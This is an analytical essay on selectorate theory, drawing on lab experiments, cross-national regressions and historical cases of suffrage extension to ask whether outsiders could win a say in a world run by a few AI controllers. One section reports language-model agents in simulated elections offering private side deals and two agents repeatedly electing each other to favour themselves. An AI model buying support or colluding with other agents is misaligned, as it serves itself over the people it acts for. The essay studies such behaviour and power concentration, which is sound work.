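Bausch (2014), in *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, compared leaders under democratic and autocratic rules. The democratic leaders invested more in public goods, and their citizens were better off on average, but the autocratic leaders earned more for themselves. The difference in leaders' earnings matches the worked example, in which the leader kept much less of her revenue when she needed more supporters.

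Bausch also tested whether democratic groups would organise better for conflict. They might, according to what appears to be the project's grant description on Grantome, a database of research grants, because an autocrat can't commit to providing public goods. People who get no private goods from her therefore have no reason to tell her what they know. Bausch found some evidence that democratic groups organised more efficiently, but they did not win a higher percentage of conflicts. This result gives little support to the idea that outsiders could bargain with AI controllers by withholding what they know.

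In a second experiment, reported in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, Bausch (2015) had leaders play a game against another group, distribute the winnings within their own group and then stand for re-selection. Leaders who needed large coalitions relied heavily on public goods. Those who needed small ones were more likely to pay particular citizens, and their past supporters received more private goods in later rounds than people who had not supported them. Past supporters of large-coalition leaders did not receive more private goods than others.

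The basic model depends on supporters expecting a sitting leader to keep rewarding them, and Bausch's players had good reason to. But the small-coalition leaders increased their own payoffs over time, which Bausch takes as a sign that leaders narrow their coalitions once they consolidate power. Some early supporters would then lose their places, as in the purges Zeilberger describes.

These results mainly concern the size of W. An experimenter would need to compare groups with the same W but different S to test whether supporters receive less from the leader when more people could replace them.

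People may also elect leaders who are generous for their own reasons. Hamman, Weber and Woon, in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, found that groups who elected a leader to decide everyone's contributions provided the public good in full, mostly by choosing leaders who cared about the group and replacing those who didn't provide the good. This supports Gallagher and Hanson's view that it matters who holds power as well as how many do. But in some groups, a bare majority used the minority's contributions for its own benefit. That minority could still vote, whereas outsiders in the assumed world had no effective vote.

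#### The threat of overthrow

The revolution constraint assumes that leaders give potential rebels just enough to prevent a revolt. *Does the Threat of Overthrow Discipline the Elites?* (Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen, 2022) tested whether people would do this. Players in its game could produce wealth by following a status ranking that gave some of them more than others. In some versions, low-status players could reset the ranking if enough of them disobeyed together. In some, high-status players could also give away part of their wealth to keep the others content.

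On average, the possibility of an overthrow did not make high-status players share more. They gave too little, and overthrows followed. A controller who made the same mistake could face a revolt that the model rules out. Outsiders would then gain little from the threat of revolt unless they carried it out.

Resetting the ranking changed who was at the top but not how many supporters a leader needed. None of these experiments seems to have let players enlarge S or W, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a leader or a losing faction would choose to.

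### Simulations with AI agents

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a group of five AI agents 20 tokens each per round. The agents could contribute to a common pool, which grew by 60 percent and was then shared equally. In many versions, a manager could reward or punish individual agents, and every five rounds the agents elected a manager by plurality vote after campaign speeches and private messages.

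When the manager's job came with no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round). With a salary of five tokens a round, these rates rose to 23.8 and 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also began offering deals, and only GPT-4o never did. Making the office more valuable led to more offers of private goods, as the theory would predict.

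Groups made up of copies of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Copies of a model may judge the candidates in the same way, which would look like an extreme loyalty norm even if none existed. Mixed groups replaced their manager in 8.3 percent of elections, as the job alternated between two models. Seyedin and colleagues did not vary W or S, so the experiment cannot show whether either model would have kept its supporters with smaller rewards if more substitutes had been available.

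An example in *LLM Economist* (2025) comes closer to a fixed winning coalition. Three AI agents elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two of them repeatedly elected each other without needing the third agent's vote. They kept their own welfare at around $8,000, while the third agent's was about 25 percent lower.

In a student thesis, *Not What You Give, But Who You Choose*, Li (2025) varies both S and W in a simulation where groups of citizens value public goods differently. Such simulations can show what a set of assumptions implies, but they can't show that real leaders behave that way. Simulations with language models could become more directly relevant if AI controllers let such models bargain on their behalf.

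### Measuring W and S in real countries

Rulers don't usually publish lists of the people whose support they need. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore estimated W from Polity, a dataset that codes countries' political institutions each year, together with data compiled by Arthur Banks. A country gets one point for each of these conditions:

- The government is not military.
- The chief executive did not inherit the job or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
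- Recruitment to the job is relatively open.
- The country has a competitive party system.

Dividing the total by four gives one of five values from 0 to 1. The measure of S is cruder still, with only three values.

Neither measure counts people, so a junta that needs five officers can have the same W as one that needs fifty, and the index cannot show whether outsiders do better under the second. The index is even less informative about the loyalty norm. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, report a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S. The two are practically the same variable, so researchers could hardly separate the effect of having more substitutes from the effect of W.

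A country run by AI controllers could also get a misleading score. Suppose elections continued but had no effect on who controlled the AI systems. The country could still have a civilian government, an elected chief executive, open recruitment and competing parties, and so score the maximum W of 1. If the controllers then abolished parties and elections, its score would fall, even though the leader still needed the same ten people.

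The index also overlaps heavily with ordinary measures of democracy, which use much of the same information about elections and parties. Clarke and Stone put the correlation at 0.8. Countries with a high W may therefore treat people well because leaders need many supporters, or because of something else that democracies tend to have, such as independent courts.

### The dispute over democracy

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claimed in 2003 to have separated the two explanations and to have found that W mattered more than the other features of democracy. They estimated that moving from the smallest coalitions to the largest reduced illiteracy by 20 to 40 percent and added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy.

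Clarke and Stone found a mistake in the 2003 study's method. A regression normally separates the effects of W and democracy by including both. The study included W but replaced the democracy score with its residuals, the part of the score that W and S could not predict. This attributed to W everything it had in common with democracy.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that when W rises by one point, the democracy score also rises by one point. A point of democracy adds eight years to life expectancy, and a point of W adds two. A regression with both variables would estimate the effect of W at two years. The 2003 method would estimate

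2 + (1 × 8) = 10

Clarke and Stone show that including the democracy residuals in the regression gives the same estimated effect of W as omitting democracy altogether. For government spending, the estimate is 7.76 either way.

They then repeated the tests with the original variables. Of the 70 coefficients they checked, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The 2003 method had exaggerated the effect of W in 64 of the 70 cases. The estimate was about three times too large for illiteracy and more than four times too large for life expectancy, so the estimated effect of 13.5 years would fall to less than three and a half.

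The result for government spending was one of those that reversed. In the original regression, a move from the smallest coalitions to the largest raised spending by 2.3 percent of GDP. After the correction, it lowered spending by 4.5 percent. Both versions also associate a larger S with higher spending, although, as Clarke and Stone's 2006 working paper explains, the theory predicts that a larger selectorate should mean fewer public goods when W stays the same. This result doesn't support the prediction, but the three-point measure of S may be too crude for it to count heavily against the theory.

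Some results still held, and the original method had understated the importance of W for investment, trade, the number of doctors and immunity to measles. Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, based on work by the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. With that measure, two results supported the theory, ten went significantly against it and 17 were inconclusive. Powell's book is about elections in democracies, so this check is probably weak evidence about very small coalitions.

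James Morrow and his coauthors on the 2003 book replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* with *Retesting Selectorate Theory: Separating the Effects of W from Other Elements of Democracy*. Separating these effects is difficult because, if needing many supporters is part of what makes a country democratic, a regression that controls for its entire democracy score also controls for some of what W is supposed to measure. Morrow and his coauthors had told Clarke and Stone privately that democracy depends on W. Clarke and Stone answered that this would not justify using residuals, and that W and democracy differed enough in the data for an ordinary regression to distinguish them.

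This dispute would matter a lot to outsiders. Suppose ten AI controllers agreed that the leader must have the support of 500 technicians. If W matters by itself, the leader should start spending much more on public goods. But if the benefits come from courts, newspapers and parties, the 500 technicians might share the money among themselves. The corrected results give outsiders good reason to want more than a larger number of essential supporters.

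#### Newer measures

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a measure of W from V-Dem, a project that rates many aspects of democracy separately. They used statistical tests to rank it against eight common measures of regime type by how well each fit data on 30 measures of what governments provide. These tests can identify the best single description of a government. But a measure of W built from democracy ratings could fit well because it captures other features of democracy, so a good fit would not show what 500 technicians would do.

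*Can't coalesce, can't constrain* challenges the theory from another direction, arguing that dictators face effective limits only when they share power with a few people, because larger groups struggle to agree and act together. Selectorate theory expects a leader to give up more as W grows. Which prediction holds may depend on how supporters can remove a leader. If any one controller could shut everything down, 500 controllers would not need to coordinate, and the leader would have to satisfy them all. If controllers could remove her only by acting together, ten who knew each other might be harder to ignore than 500 who did not.

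### Oil, aid and revolt

The closest real comparison to a government with AI revenue is one that depends on oil or foreign aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used such governments to test their model of revolt. They predicted that a growing threat of revolt would lead leaders with small coalitions and plenty of free resources to cut coordination goods.

The measure of coordination goods averaged four indicators: civil liberties, the number of radios per person, the number of general strikes (a proxy for freedom of assembly), and whether the government reported its tax revenue (a proxy for transparency). The measure of the threat compared the current number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, attempted assassinations and revolutions with the number five years earlier. A rise counted as a growing threat.

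The main regression covers 108 countries between 1972 and 1994 and controls for income, population, the year and the existing level of coordination goods. In countries with the smallest coalitions, oil or aid worth another 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in coordination goods five years later. In countries with the largest coalitions, oil and aid made no significant difference.

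The next table shows estimated changes in the index of coordination goods after five years, based on the published coefficients and oil or aid worth 10 percent of GDP. A fifth of a standard deviation is roughly 0.1.

| | Growing threat | Declining threat |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, smallest coalitions | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Oil, largest coalitions | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Aid, smallest coalitions | −0.12 | −0.02 |
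| Aid, largest coalitions | −0.02 | −0.09 |

The first column fits the prediction well. The second is harder to explain, because oil should matter less when the threat to leaders is declining, but its estimated effect in small coalitions is no weaker then. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replace W with Polity's democracy score, oil's effect is nearly twice as strong under a declining threat as under a growing one. They acknowledge that oil's effect remains strong, but point out that oil and aid together have no statistically significant effect when the threat is declining. Aid therefore fits their explanation better than oil does.

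The paper also reports that, under a growing threat, moving from the smallest coalitions to the largest changes later coordination goods by more than one standard deviation. This calculation seems to omit another regression term that makes the effect of W smaller in richer countries. If the income figures are in dollars, that term would cancel nearly the whole difference for a country with a per-person income of $3,000. The result for free resources doesn't depend on this calculation.

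#### Changes in coalition size

A separate set of regressions covers changes in W itself in 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. Under a growing threat, each additional 10 percent of GDP in oil exports was associated with an average fall in W of about 0.02 among countries that already had relatively small coalitions. Since W moves in steps of 0.25, this is equivalent to one country in twelve dropping one step while the rest stayed the same. When the threat was declining, oil had no significant effect on W, but it did have a significant effect on Polity's score, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used as an alternative measure.

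Aid helped enlarge coalitions only where coalition size (W) was already above about 0.3 and the threat was growing. Below that level, its estimated effect was negative but not statistically significant. The paper cites Chad as a case where a leader under pressure tightened his hold while his government relied on oil or aid. In 2005, Chad changed its law to let the president serve a third term. Peru and Bulgaria faced similar pressure without much oil or aid, and both became more democratic.

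#### How well the threat is measured

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of threat "primitive". Leaders try to stop revolts before they begin, so a successful government may have few riots either because people are content or because they are terrified. The measure also captures only changes, so a country with constant, enormous protests would show no increase, while one with its first few demonstrations might.

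General strikes are another difficulty because they count as evidence of both freedom of assembly and a threat. A wave of strikes would raise the index of coordination goods, which might then fall when the strikes ended, even if the government had done nothing. This probably doesn't explain the main result, since Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found a similar pattern when they used civil liberties alone.

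AI policing would make the measure almost useless. If the police stopped every protest before it started, the threat would appear to be declining in any country that had recently had riots. In the data, small-coalition governments with more oil allowed fewer coordination goods even when the threat was declining. This is a small reason to doubt that AI controllers would restore a free press once they felt safe, although these leaders may still have feared a revolt that the measure missed.

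### From oil states to AI states

In the assumed world, AI revenue would be worth far more than 10 percent of GDP. Nothing in the data justifies extending the estimated effect to free resources equal to the whole of GDP, since all the governments covered still needed human police and soldiers. If the effect stayed linear, resources on that scale would be associated with a fall of about two standard deviations in coordination goods in the smallest coalitions.

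The selectorates would also differ in size. Autocracies with rigged elections combine a small W with a very large S, but in the assumed world S might be only 20, so the leader would have to pay her supporters more.

Ethnic exclusion offers a better way to study people outside the selectorate. In *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, Bormann, Hug and a co-author propose measuring S as the share of the population in ethnic groups that face no political discrimination, and W as the share in groups that are represented in power. Suppose one group with 60 percent of the population governs, another with 25 percent is free to compete for power, and a third with 15 percent faces political discrimination. W is then 60 percent, S is 85 percent and the remaining 15 percent are outsiders. Researchers could use this measure to test whether governments provide less to outsiders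 than to groups that are merely out of power.

The measure would still overstate W in many countries, because a few leaders from an ethnic group may hold power while most of its members have none. Even governments that exclude most of the population have usually needed its labour. Apartheid South Africa denied most of its people the vote, but its mines and farms could not have operated without their labour.

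## Historical evidence on who extended the vote and why

Elites have extended the vote hundreds of times since the early nineteenth century. If they usually did so because they feared revolution, outsiders who cannot revolt are unlikely to gain it. If rival parties did so to beat each other, outsiders might gain the vote without posing a threat, as long as elections still decide who governs.

### Studies of many extensions

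Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, asked whether excluded groups forced their way into politics or elites let them in voluntarily. His data cover the whole world from the start of representative government. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, reports that Przeworski analysed 348 extensions of the vote and found that they were more frequent after political unrest. Przeworski concludes that the poorer classes fought their way in, and that the parties they then joined used votes for women to compete with each other.

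He found little or no support for Lizzeri and Persico's idea that elites extend the vote to end patronage. Army size didn't matter either, although a government that needs soldiers might be expected to reward them with the vote.

His statistics leave out the United States, where the states set their own voting rules, and every case in which a government took the vote away, so they can show what came before an extension but not how long it lasted.

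Przeworski also questions Acemoglu and Robinson's use of imperial Germany as a case of welfare without the vote. Germany introduced broad male suffrage when it unified, so they have to argue that the vote there had little effect.

#### Revolutions in other countries

Riots at home are a poor test of whether fear leads to reform, because reform campaigners may have organised them. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked instead at revolutions abroad, which could frighten an elite and encourage its opponents while being unrelated to the elite's own plans for reform.

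The main data cover 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938. Each additional major revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major reform that year. A country with a 4 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year would then have a chance of about 7 percent.

The events of 1848 fit this pattern well. Revolution broke out in Paris on 22 February, and by 29 March the governments of Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Belgium had announced concessions on the vote.

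Revolutions came in waves, so their effects are hard to separate from those of anything else that spread across Europe in the same years, such as liberal ideas or bad harvests. The country and the year together account for 98 percent of the variation in Aidt and Jensen's simplest measure of the threat of revolution. They try to get around this by using distance, since a nearby revolution should be more frightening than a distant one. In one set of estimates, a revolution very close by was associated with a rise of about 3.4 points, and the effect shrank by about 1.9 points for every 1,000 kilometres. This is better evidence that fear mattered, though ideas might also have spread more easily between neighbours.

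Where incomes were more unequal, elites were less willing to respond to revolutions abroad by extending the vote, presumably because they had more to lose from democracy. Aidt and Jensen's published coefficients imply that the effect of a revolution abroad disappears at a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.53, within their data's range of 0.47 to 0.56. The exact threshold is doubtful, because their estimate of the effect in a country with average inequality is higher than the published coefficients imply. But a world in which a few controllers received nearly all income would be far more unequal than any country in the data.

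In Aidt and Jensen's model, the elite can also repress a revolt, which always works but has a cost. The elite prefers to extend the vote only if repression costs more than the permanent loss from democracy. Suppose democracy would cost each member of the elite 10 a year, and each year's loss counts for 90 percent as much as the same loss a year earlier. The total loss is then worth 100, so the elite will extend the vote only if repression would cost each member more than 100. AI policing could bring the cost of repression close to zero.

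Fear of revolution may also have worked indirectly. Aidt and Jensen accept that a revolution abroad could have strengthened reformers within a divided elite, who could then tell their opponents that only reform would prevent one at home. In that case, outsiders would have helped one faction beat another simply because they seemed to be a threat.

#### The Swing riots

Between August 1830 and the following spring, farm labourers in England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money in what became known as the Swing riots. Voters elected a House of Commons shortly before most of the riots and another shortly afterwards. The second election was effectively a referendum on a parliamentary reform bill that the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

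Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, located 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot raised the share of a constituency's seats won by Whigs and their radical allies by about half a percentage point. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no significant effect. The number of riots also didn't predict how the same places had voted in 1830, which suggests that the rioters weren't simply concentrated in areas that already supported reform.

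The average share of seats won by reformers rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. By Aidt and Franck's main estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 percent. They call this about half of the increase, though it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole change.

The labourers who rioted did not get the vote. In the towns, the Great Reform Act of 1832 gave it to people whose homes were worth at least £10 a year, and the electorate grew from 2–3 percent of the population to 4–6 percent. Aidt and Franck suggest that existing voters may have hoped the reform would separate the poor from the radicals who could have led them. People who controlled AI and feared sabotage could similarly admit only a few thousand engineers who knew how to damage the systems.

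Whig leaders had wanted reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new property-owning voters to support them. Fear of revolt therefore seems to have helped a faction that already wanted to widen the vote.

#### Rulers who made mistakes

Treisman thinks elites usually did not know what they were doing, contrary to the assumption in all these accounts. He examined 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and judged, on a five-point scale, whether each fitted any of several theories in which rulers deliberately share power. He also judged whether the rulers' mistakes had contributed.

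Between 22 and 39 percent of cases probably fitted at least one of the theories, depending on how he defined democratisation. Mistakes probably contributed to 67 to 85 percent. The theory that fitted the most cases, in which deadlocked groups agree to a compromise, fitted only 12 to 24 percent. The theory that one faction widens the vote to beat another can't have fitted more than that, and Lizzeri and Persico's theory fitted 1 or 2 percent.

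Louis-Philippe of France underestimated his opponents in 1848 and neither compromised nor used force in time. Augusto Pinochet called a referendum in Chile because he overestimated his popularity. Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that he hoped would strengthen the Soviet system, but they undermined it.

Treisman's figures probably make mistakes look more important than they were. He defines a mistake as a choice with a worse expected result than some other available choice, given the true probabilities. Nobody knows what those probabilities were in Paris in 1848, and it is easy to find a blunder once a ruler has fallen. He also studied only cases that led to democracy, so his figures don't show how often rulers made the same mistakes and survived.

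Still, AI controllers could misjudge their position. Treisman points out that a ruler who loses a vote he expected to win may split the elite around him. A leader of AI controllers who kept elections for show could make the same mistake if some of her colleagues took the result seriously. Good advice from AI systems might make such errors rarer if she followed it.

### Four contests for outsiders' support

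Studies of hundreds of episodes can't show in much detail what a losing faction offered or how its rival replied. The table compares four cases in which at least one faction had something to gain from people with little power.

| Case | Losing faction | How outsiders could help | What else they could offer | Was the gain kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 508/7 BC | Cleisthenes and his allies | Driving out his rival's soldiers | Military service | Mostly, until 322 BC |
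| Britain, 1867 | Conservatives | Voting in later elections | Work, taxes, an end to protests | Yes |
| Women's suffrage | Varied by country | Voting in later elections | Work, taxes | In nearly all countries |
| North Carolina, 1890s | Republicans and Populists | Voting for joint candidates | Work, taxes | No |

#### Athens

After Athens expelled its last tyrant in 510 BC, two aristocrats, Cleisthenes and Isagoras, competed to lead the city. The Greek historian Herodotus says that Cleisthenes was losing and brought the common people over to his side. Isagoras responded by asking King Cleomenes of Sparta for help. Cleisthenes fled, and Cleomenes arrived with a small force and expelled 700 families.

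Cleomenes then tried to dissolve the city's council and hand power to 300 of Isagoras's supporters. The council refused, and Athenians besieged the Spartans and Isagoras on the Acropolis. The Spartans left under a truce on the third day, and the Athenians recalled Cleisthenes. He reorganised the citizens into ten tribes, and each tribe supplied 50 members of a new Council of 500.

Isagoras tried to make the people's support worthless by bringing in soldiers who did not depend on it, instead of offering the people more than Cleisthenes did. He failed because the force was small enough for a crowd to trap. Automated weapons would let a faction do the same with much less risk.

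The Athenians also had good reason to expect Cleisthenes to keep his promises. They had driven out his enemies while he was in exile, so they could probably have driven him out too. If a faction of AI controllers won with the help of outsiders, it might have nothing to fear from them afterwards.

The evidence for this case is thin. Herodotus wrote more than half a century later, and no surviving source records exactly what Cleisthenes had promised before the siege. Many of the commoners were probably already in the selectorate, since poor citizens could attend the assembly before the reforms. For them, the reforms came closer to enlarging the winning coalition. But Aristotle says that Cleisthenes also enrolled foreigners and slaves as citizens, which would have enlarged the selectorate.

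Athenian democracy lasted, apart from two short periods of oligarchy in 411 and 404 BC, until 322 BC, when Macedon defeated Athens and limited political rights to wealthier citizens. Women and most slaves had never had political rights.

#### Britain in 1867

Britain's Conservatives had split in 1846 and had since held office only briefly, without a majority. In 1866 William Gladstone, a leading member of the Liberal government, proposed giving the vote to better-paid urban workers. The Conservatives and some Liberals defeated the plan. The government resigned, and the Conservatives again took office without a majority.

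Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the House of Commons, then passed a reform that went much further than Gladstone's. It gave the vote to most male heads of household in the towns and roughly doubled the electorate. Disraeli resisted Gladstone's proposed changes but accepted several from radical members of Parliament, even though the radicals' changes added far more voters. He seems to have cared more about defeating Gladstone than about exactly who got the vote. The historian Maurice Cowling explained the Act mainly this way.

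The rival explanation is popular pressure. In July 1866 a Reform League meeting in Hyde Park led to a major clash with the police. A huge crowd met there again in May 1867 despite a government ban, and the authorities did not stop it. Less than two weeks later, Disraeli accepted the change that added the most voters.

The timing supports this explanation, but Disraeli also needed radical votes in the Commons that month. Both accounts are probably partly right. The protests made it hard for the government to do nothing, while party competition helps explain why the Conservatives went further than the Liberals had proposed. If protest had been the only reason, a smaller concession might have been enough, as in 1832.

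Disraeli's party was weak, but it was in office and could use the votes of radical MPs to change the law. Many losing factions lack that advantage. A faction of AI controllers that could not give anyone access to the systems might promise outsiders a say but be unable to provide it.

The Conservatives also took a risk. Treisman notes that Lord Derby, the prime minister, thought the bill "a leap in the dark". The party lost the next election, in 1868, and did not win a majority until 1874. Later governments let the new voters keep the vote and in 1884 extended similar rights to the counties.

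The reform seems to have also benefited people who already had power. *Ballot or Bullet* (2022) compares towns around the 1868 election and finds that violence fell more where the Act had given more people the vote. It attributes much of the drop to greater political influence and local economic growth. AI controllers with effective policing and their own source of revenue would have much less interest in reduced violence or local growth.

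#### Women's suffrage

The 1867 Act excluded women. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed including them and lost by 196 votes to 73. Acemoglu and Robinson say their theory of revolution isn't meant to explain votes for women, which they think depended more on social values.

Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, sorts countries by how women gained the vote. In 44 percent, women gained it gradually, after some men already had it. In 28 percent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed it, and in 15 percent, women gained it through a reform that covered all citizens. The remaining cases were mixed. Teele argues that where the change was gradual, politicians who faced competition supported it if they thought women would tend to vote for their party.

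Electoral competition can give a party a reason to extend the vote. Suppose a party has the support of 45 percent of men and expects to win 60 percent of women. If equal numbers of men and women voted, its share would rise to 52.5 percent, so it would want women to vote and its rival would not. If it already had 55 percent of men, it would win without women and could ignore them. But a party with only 45 percent may not be in government, so it might have to wait for a coalition or a divided parliament to change the law.

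Teele's book *Forging the Franchise* compares Britain, France and the United States. In Britain before the First World War, many Liberals feared that a limited reform would add mostly wealthier women, who would vote Conservative. The largest peaceful suffrage organisation responded in 1912 by supporting Labour candidates, which gave the Liberals a reason to fear refusing reform. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30, an age limit that kept women from outnumbering men in the electorate. Younger women got the vote in 1928.

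In France, the Chamber of Deputies voted for women's suffrage by a large majority in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922. The Radicals had enough votes in the Senate to block the reform, and they feared that Catholic women would follow priests' advice and vote for their opponents.

In the United States, several western states gave women the vote before the rest of the country did. Women there could then vote in national elections, so both main parties had reason to seek their support, and in 1916 both endorsed women's suffrage as long as each state could decide. The Nineteenth Amendment followed in 1920. Women who had the vote could use it to help women elsewhere who did not. Outsiders would have no such help if every faction of AI controllers excluded them at once.

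DuBois points out in *Woman Suffrage and the Left* that, in the overwhelming majority of cases, a women's movement had demanded the vote before politicians granted it. This is consistent with Teele's account, because an organised movement could tell parties how women might vote and, as in Britain, campaign against a party that refused.

Women have kept the vote in nearly all these countries, but the vote did not always bring them lasting benefits. The United States Congress funded health care for mothers and infants in 1921, when politicians feared that women would vote as a bloc. By 1929 politicians no longer feared this, and Congress let the programme lapse.

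#### The American South

Black men in the South gained the vote after the Civil War, but by the 1890s white Democrats had used violence, fraud and changes to election rules to make much of that vote ineffective. In North Carolina, for example, the state legislature indirectly controlled who ran the counties, so Black majorities in some eastern counties could not choose their local governments.

In 1892 the Democrats won the state's governorship with slightly less than half the vote. The opposition vote was split between Republicans, many of them Black, and Populists, most of them white farmers in debt. Neither party had much chance alone, but together they had slightly more votes than the Democrats.

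In 1894 North Carolina's Populists and Republicans agreed to support many of the same candidates, an arrangement known as Fusion, and won control of the legislature. They restored local elections and made it easier to register and vote. More Black candidates won office, and in 1896 voters elected a Republican governor and sent George Henry White, a Black lawyer, to Congress. Black men already had the right to vote, so Fusion did not enlarge the selectorate in law, but it made their votes necessary to a winning coalition again.

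In 1898 the Democrats campaigned for white supremacy rather than offering Black voters more than Fusion did. Armed groups intimidated Black voters and their white allies during the campaign, and the Democrats won back the legislature. Two days after the election, armed white men in Wilmington killed an unknown number of Black residents and forced the elected city government to resign, and the federal government did not intervene.

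The new legislature then proposed a literacy test and a poll tax, which voters approved in 1900. Men who could have voted before 1867, or whose ancestors could, were exempt from the literacy test if they registered by 1908. This protected most illiterate white men and almost no Black men. Other southern states passed similar rules. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

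White politicians then had almost no reason to compete for Black votes, and some who had once sought them welcomed the change. Tom Watson, a Populist leader in Georgia, appealed to Black farmers in 1892 but supported taking away their vote by 1906. He argued that white men could not safely disagree while either side could turn to Black voters. This was close to a pact between factions to exclude outsiders, and it lasted for decades because Black residents had lost their votes, the only thing the factions wanted from them.

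The historian Alexander Keyssar describes similar reversals outside the South, for women in New Jersey and for poor people who depended on public support. The US Constitution had left voting rights largely to the states, which made those rights easier to withdraw. In Aidt and Jensen's list of 22 European countries, 13 restricted the vote at least once in law or in practice, sometimes by abandoning democracy altogether. Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that an elite can't take the vote back therefore looks too strong, even for states that still needed their people.

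### Outsiders whom nobody needed

The people in all four cases worked and paid taxes, and many of the men could fight. Their governments all depended on them. We can still ask how much each kind of leverage helped.

The ability to fight was decisive in Athens, but later evidence is mixed. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues found in *Martial Origins of Democracy* that conscription made extensions of the vote more likely only during wars, when the conscripts were in service. Using one method, Aidt and Jensen found that being at war was associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but using a second method they found no significant effect. Soldiers may therefore have had leverage only while governments needed them. A government with an automated army would not need soldiers even in wartime.

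Doing essential work did not reliably win people the vote. Women in both Britain and France did such work during the First World War, but French women waited 26 years longer for the vote. Landowners in the American South depended on Black labourers to grow cotton and tobacco, but southern states disfranchised those labourers. Employers can get the work they need without workers' consent, especially if the workers are too poor to strike or would face violence if they did.

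So losing their economic value would not remove everything that has won outsiders a say in the past. But these cases can't show that people who had lost all their economic value could gain a say. French women and Black labourers could feed themselves and their families by working, while outsiders in the assumed world might depend on controllers even for food.

Women's suffrage is the closest case to outsiders with little leverage. Some British campaigners smashed windows and set fire to buildings, but women had no army and no realistic prospect of overthrowing a government. They could mainly offer politicians their future votes. In many countries that was enough to win suffrage, because parties can want the support of outsiders they neither fear nor employ.

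Women had one advantage that most outsiders would lack. Nearly every voter had a mother, wife, sister or daughter who could not vote, but few of a million outsiders would be related to one of 20 controllers.

More importantly, women's votes were valuable only because politicians who lost an election gave up office. If the assumed world had no elections, a faction would not have this reason to want outsiders' support. If elections continued and enough undecided controllers followed the result, a faction might want outsiders' votes for the same reasons that parties wanted women's. It would also have to overcome any rival that expected to lose from extending the vote. In France, the Senate kept blocking women's suffrage until the Third Republic collapsed in 1940, and a provisional government without a Senate gave women the vote in 1944.

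## Who is still essential to those who control AI in 2026

Governments that denied people the vote still needed most of them to work, pay taxes or fight. Several writers expect AI to end that need, and with it the main reason elites have had to share power. Most of these writers treat the elite as a single actor, which would have no rival to outbid and so no reason to seek outsiders' support. They also write mostly about the future. In 2026 the people who controlled AI still depended on several other groups, though on some far more than others.

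### The argument that rulers will stop needing the public

Boix (2021) gives an early version of the argument in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*. He argues that democracy lasts when the people who lose elections still prefer it to what they could get by imposing a dictatorship, minus what they would lose in imposing it. If machines did all the work, the owners of capital would receive all the income from production, and a majority without wages would want to tax it, so owners would have more to fear from elections. AI surveillance, and perhaps robot police, would also make it easier to exclude the majority.

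Boix was still fairly optimistic about rich countries. He argued that politicians who fear losing elections have a reason to deal with the problems AI causes, and that people who are already very rich should mind taxes less. He also noted that no democracy between 1800 and 2007 collapsed once its income per person had passed $10,000. But all those rich democracies needed their workers, so their record is weak evidence about a country that doesn't.

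His point about taxes also depends on what outsiders ask for. With the square-root welfare function used earlier, a controller with an income of 100 loses one unit of welfare if she pays 19 in tax. If her income is 10,000, the same payment lowers her welfare by about 0.1, but a 19 percent tax lowers it by 10. Growth would therefore make her more willing to give outsiders a fixed income but less willing to give them a fixed share.

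Boix mainly sets owners against workers, so he treats the elite almost as a single actor. But he warns that the owners of AI might use their political influence to keep rivals out of the market, and he recommends antitrust policy to stop a closed elite from forming. In 2021 he thought that in the most probable future, firms would still need very highly skilled workers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* adds the people who carry out a government's orders. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, individually or as whole units, and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. AI systems that did these jobs would remove both checks. The important rivalry in this account is between firms and between states. A state that keeps human soldiers may lose to one with automated weapons, and a company that insists on human supervision may lose to one that doesn't. This competition gives each ruler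 a reason to rely on fewer people, whereas competition between factions inside a state might give rulers a reason to seek more support.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a more extreme outcome, which he considers a tail risk. Today, a family that owns a car factory has to sell cars, and it pays wages and taxes in the process. If it converted the factory to make robots that could grow its food and serve its meals, it would not need to sell anything, and the government would have no transactions to tax. Carvalho concludes that such an elite would have no material interest in anyone else's health, productivity or welfare, and no incentive to support a universal basic income.

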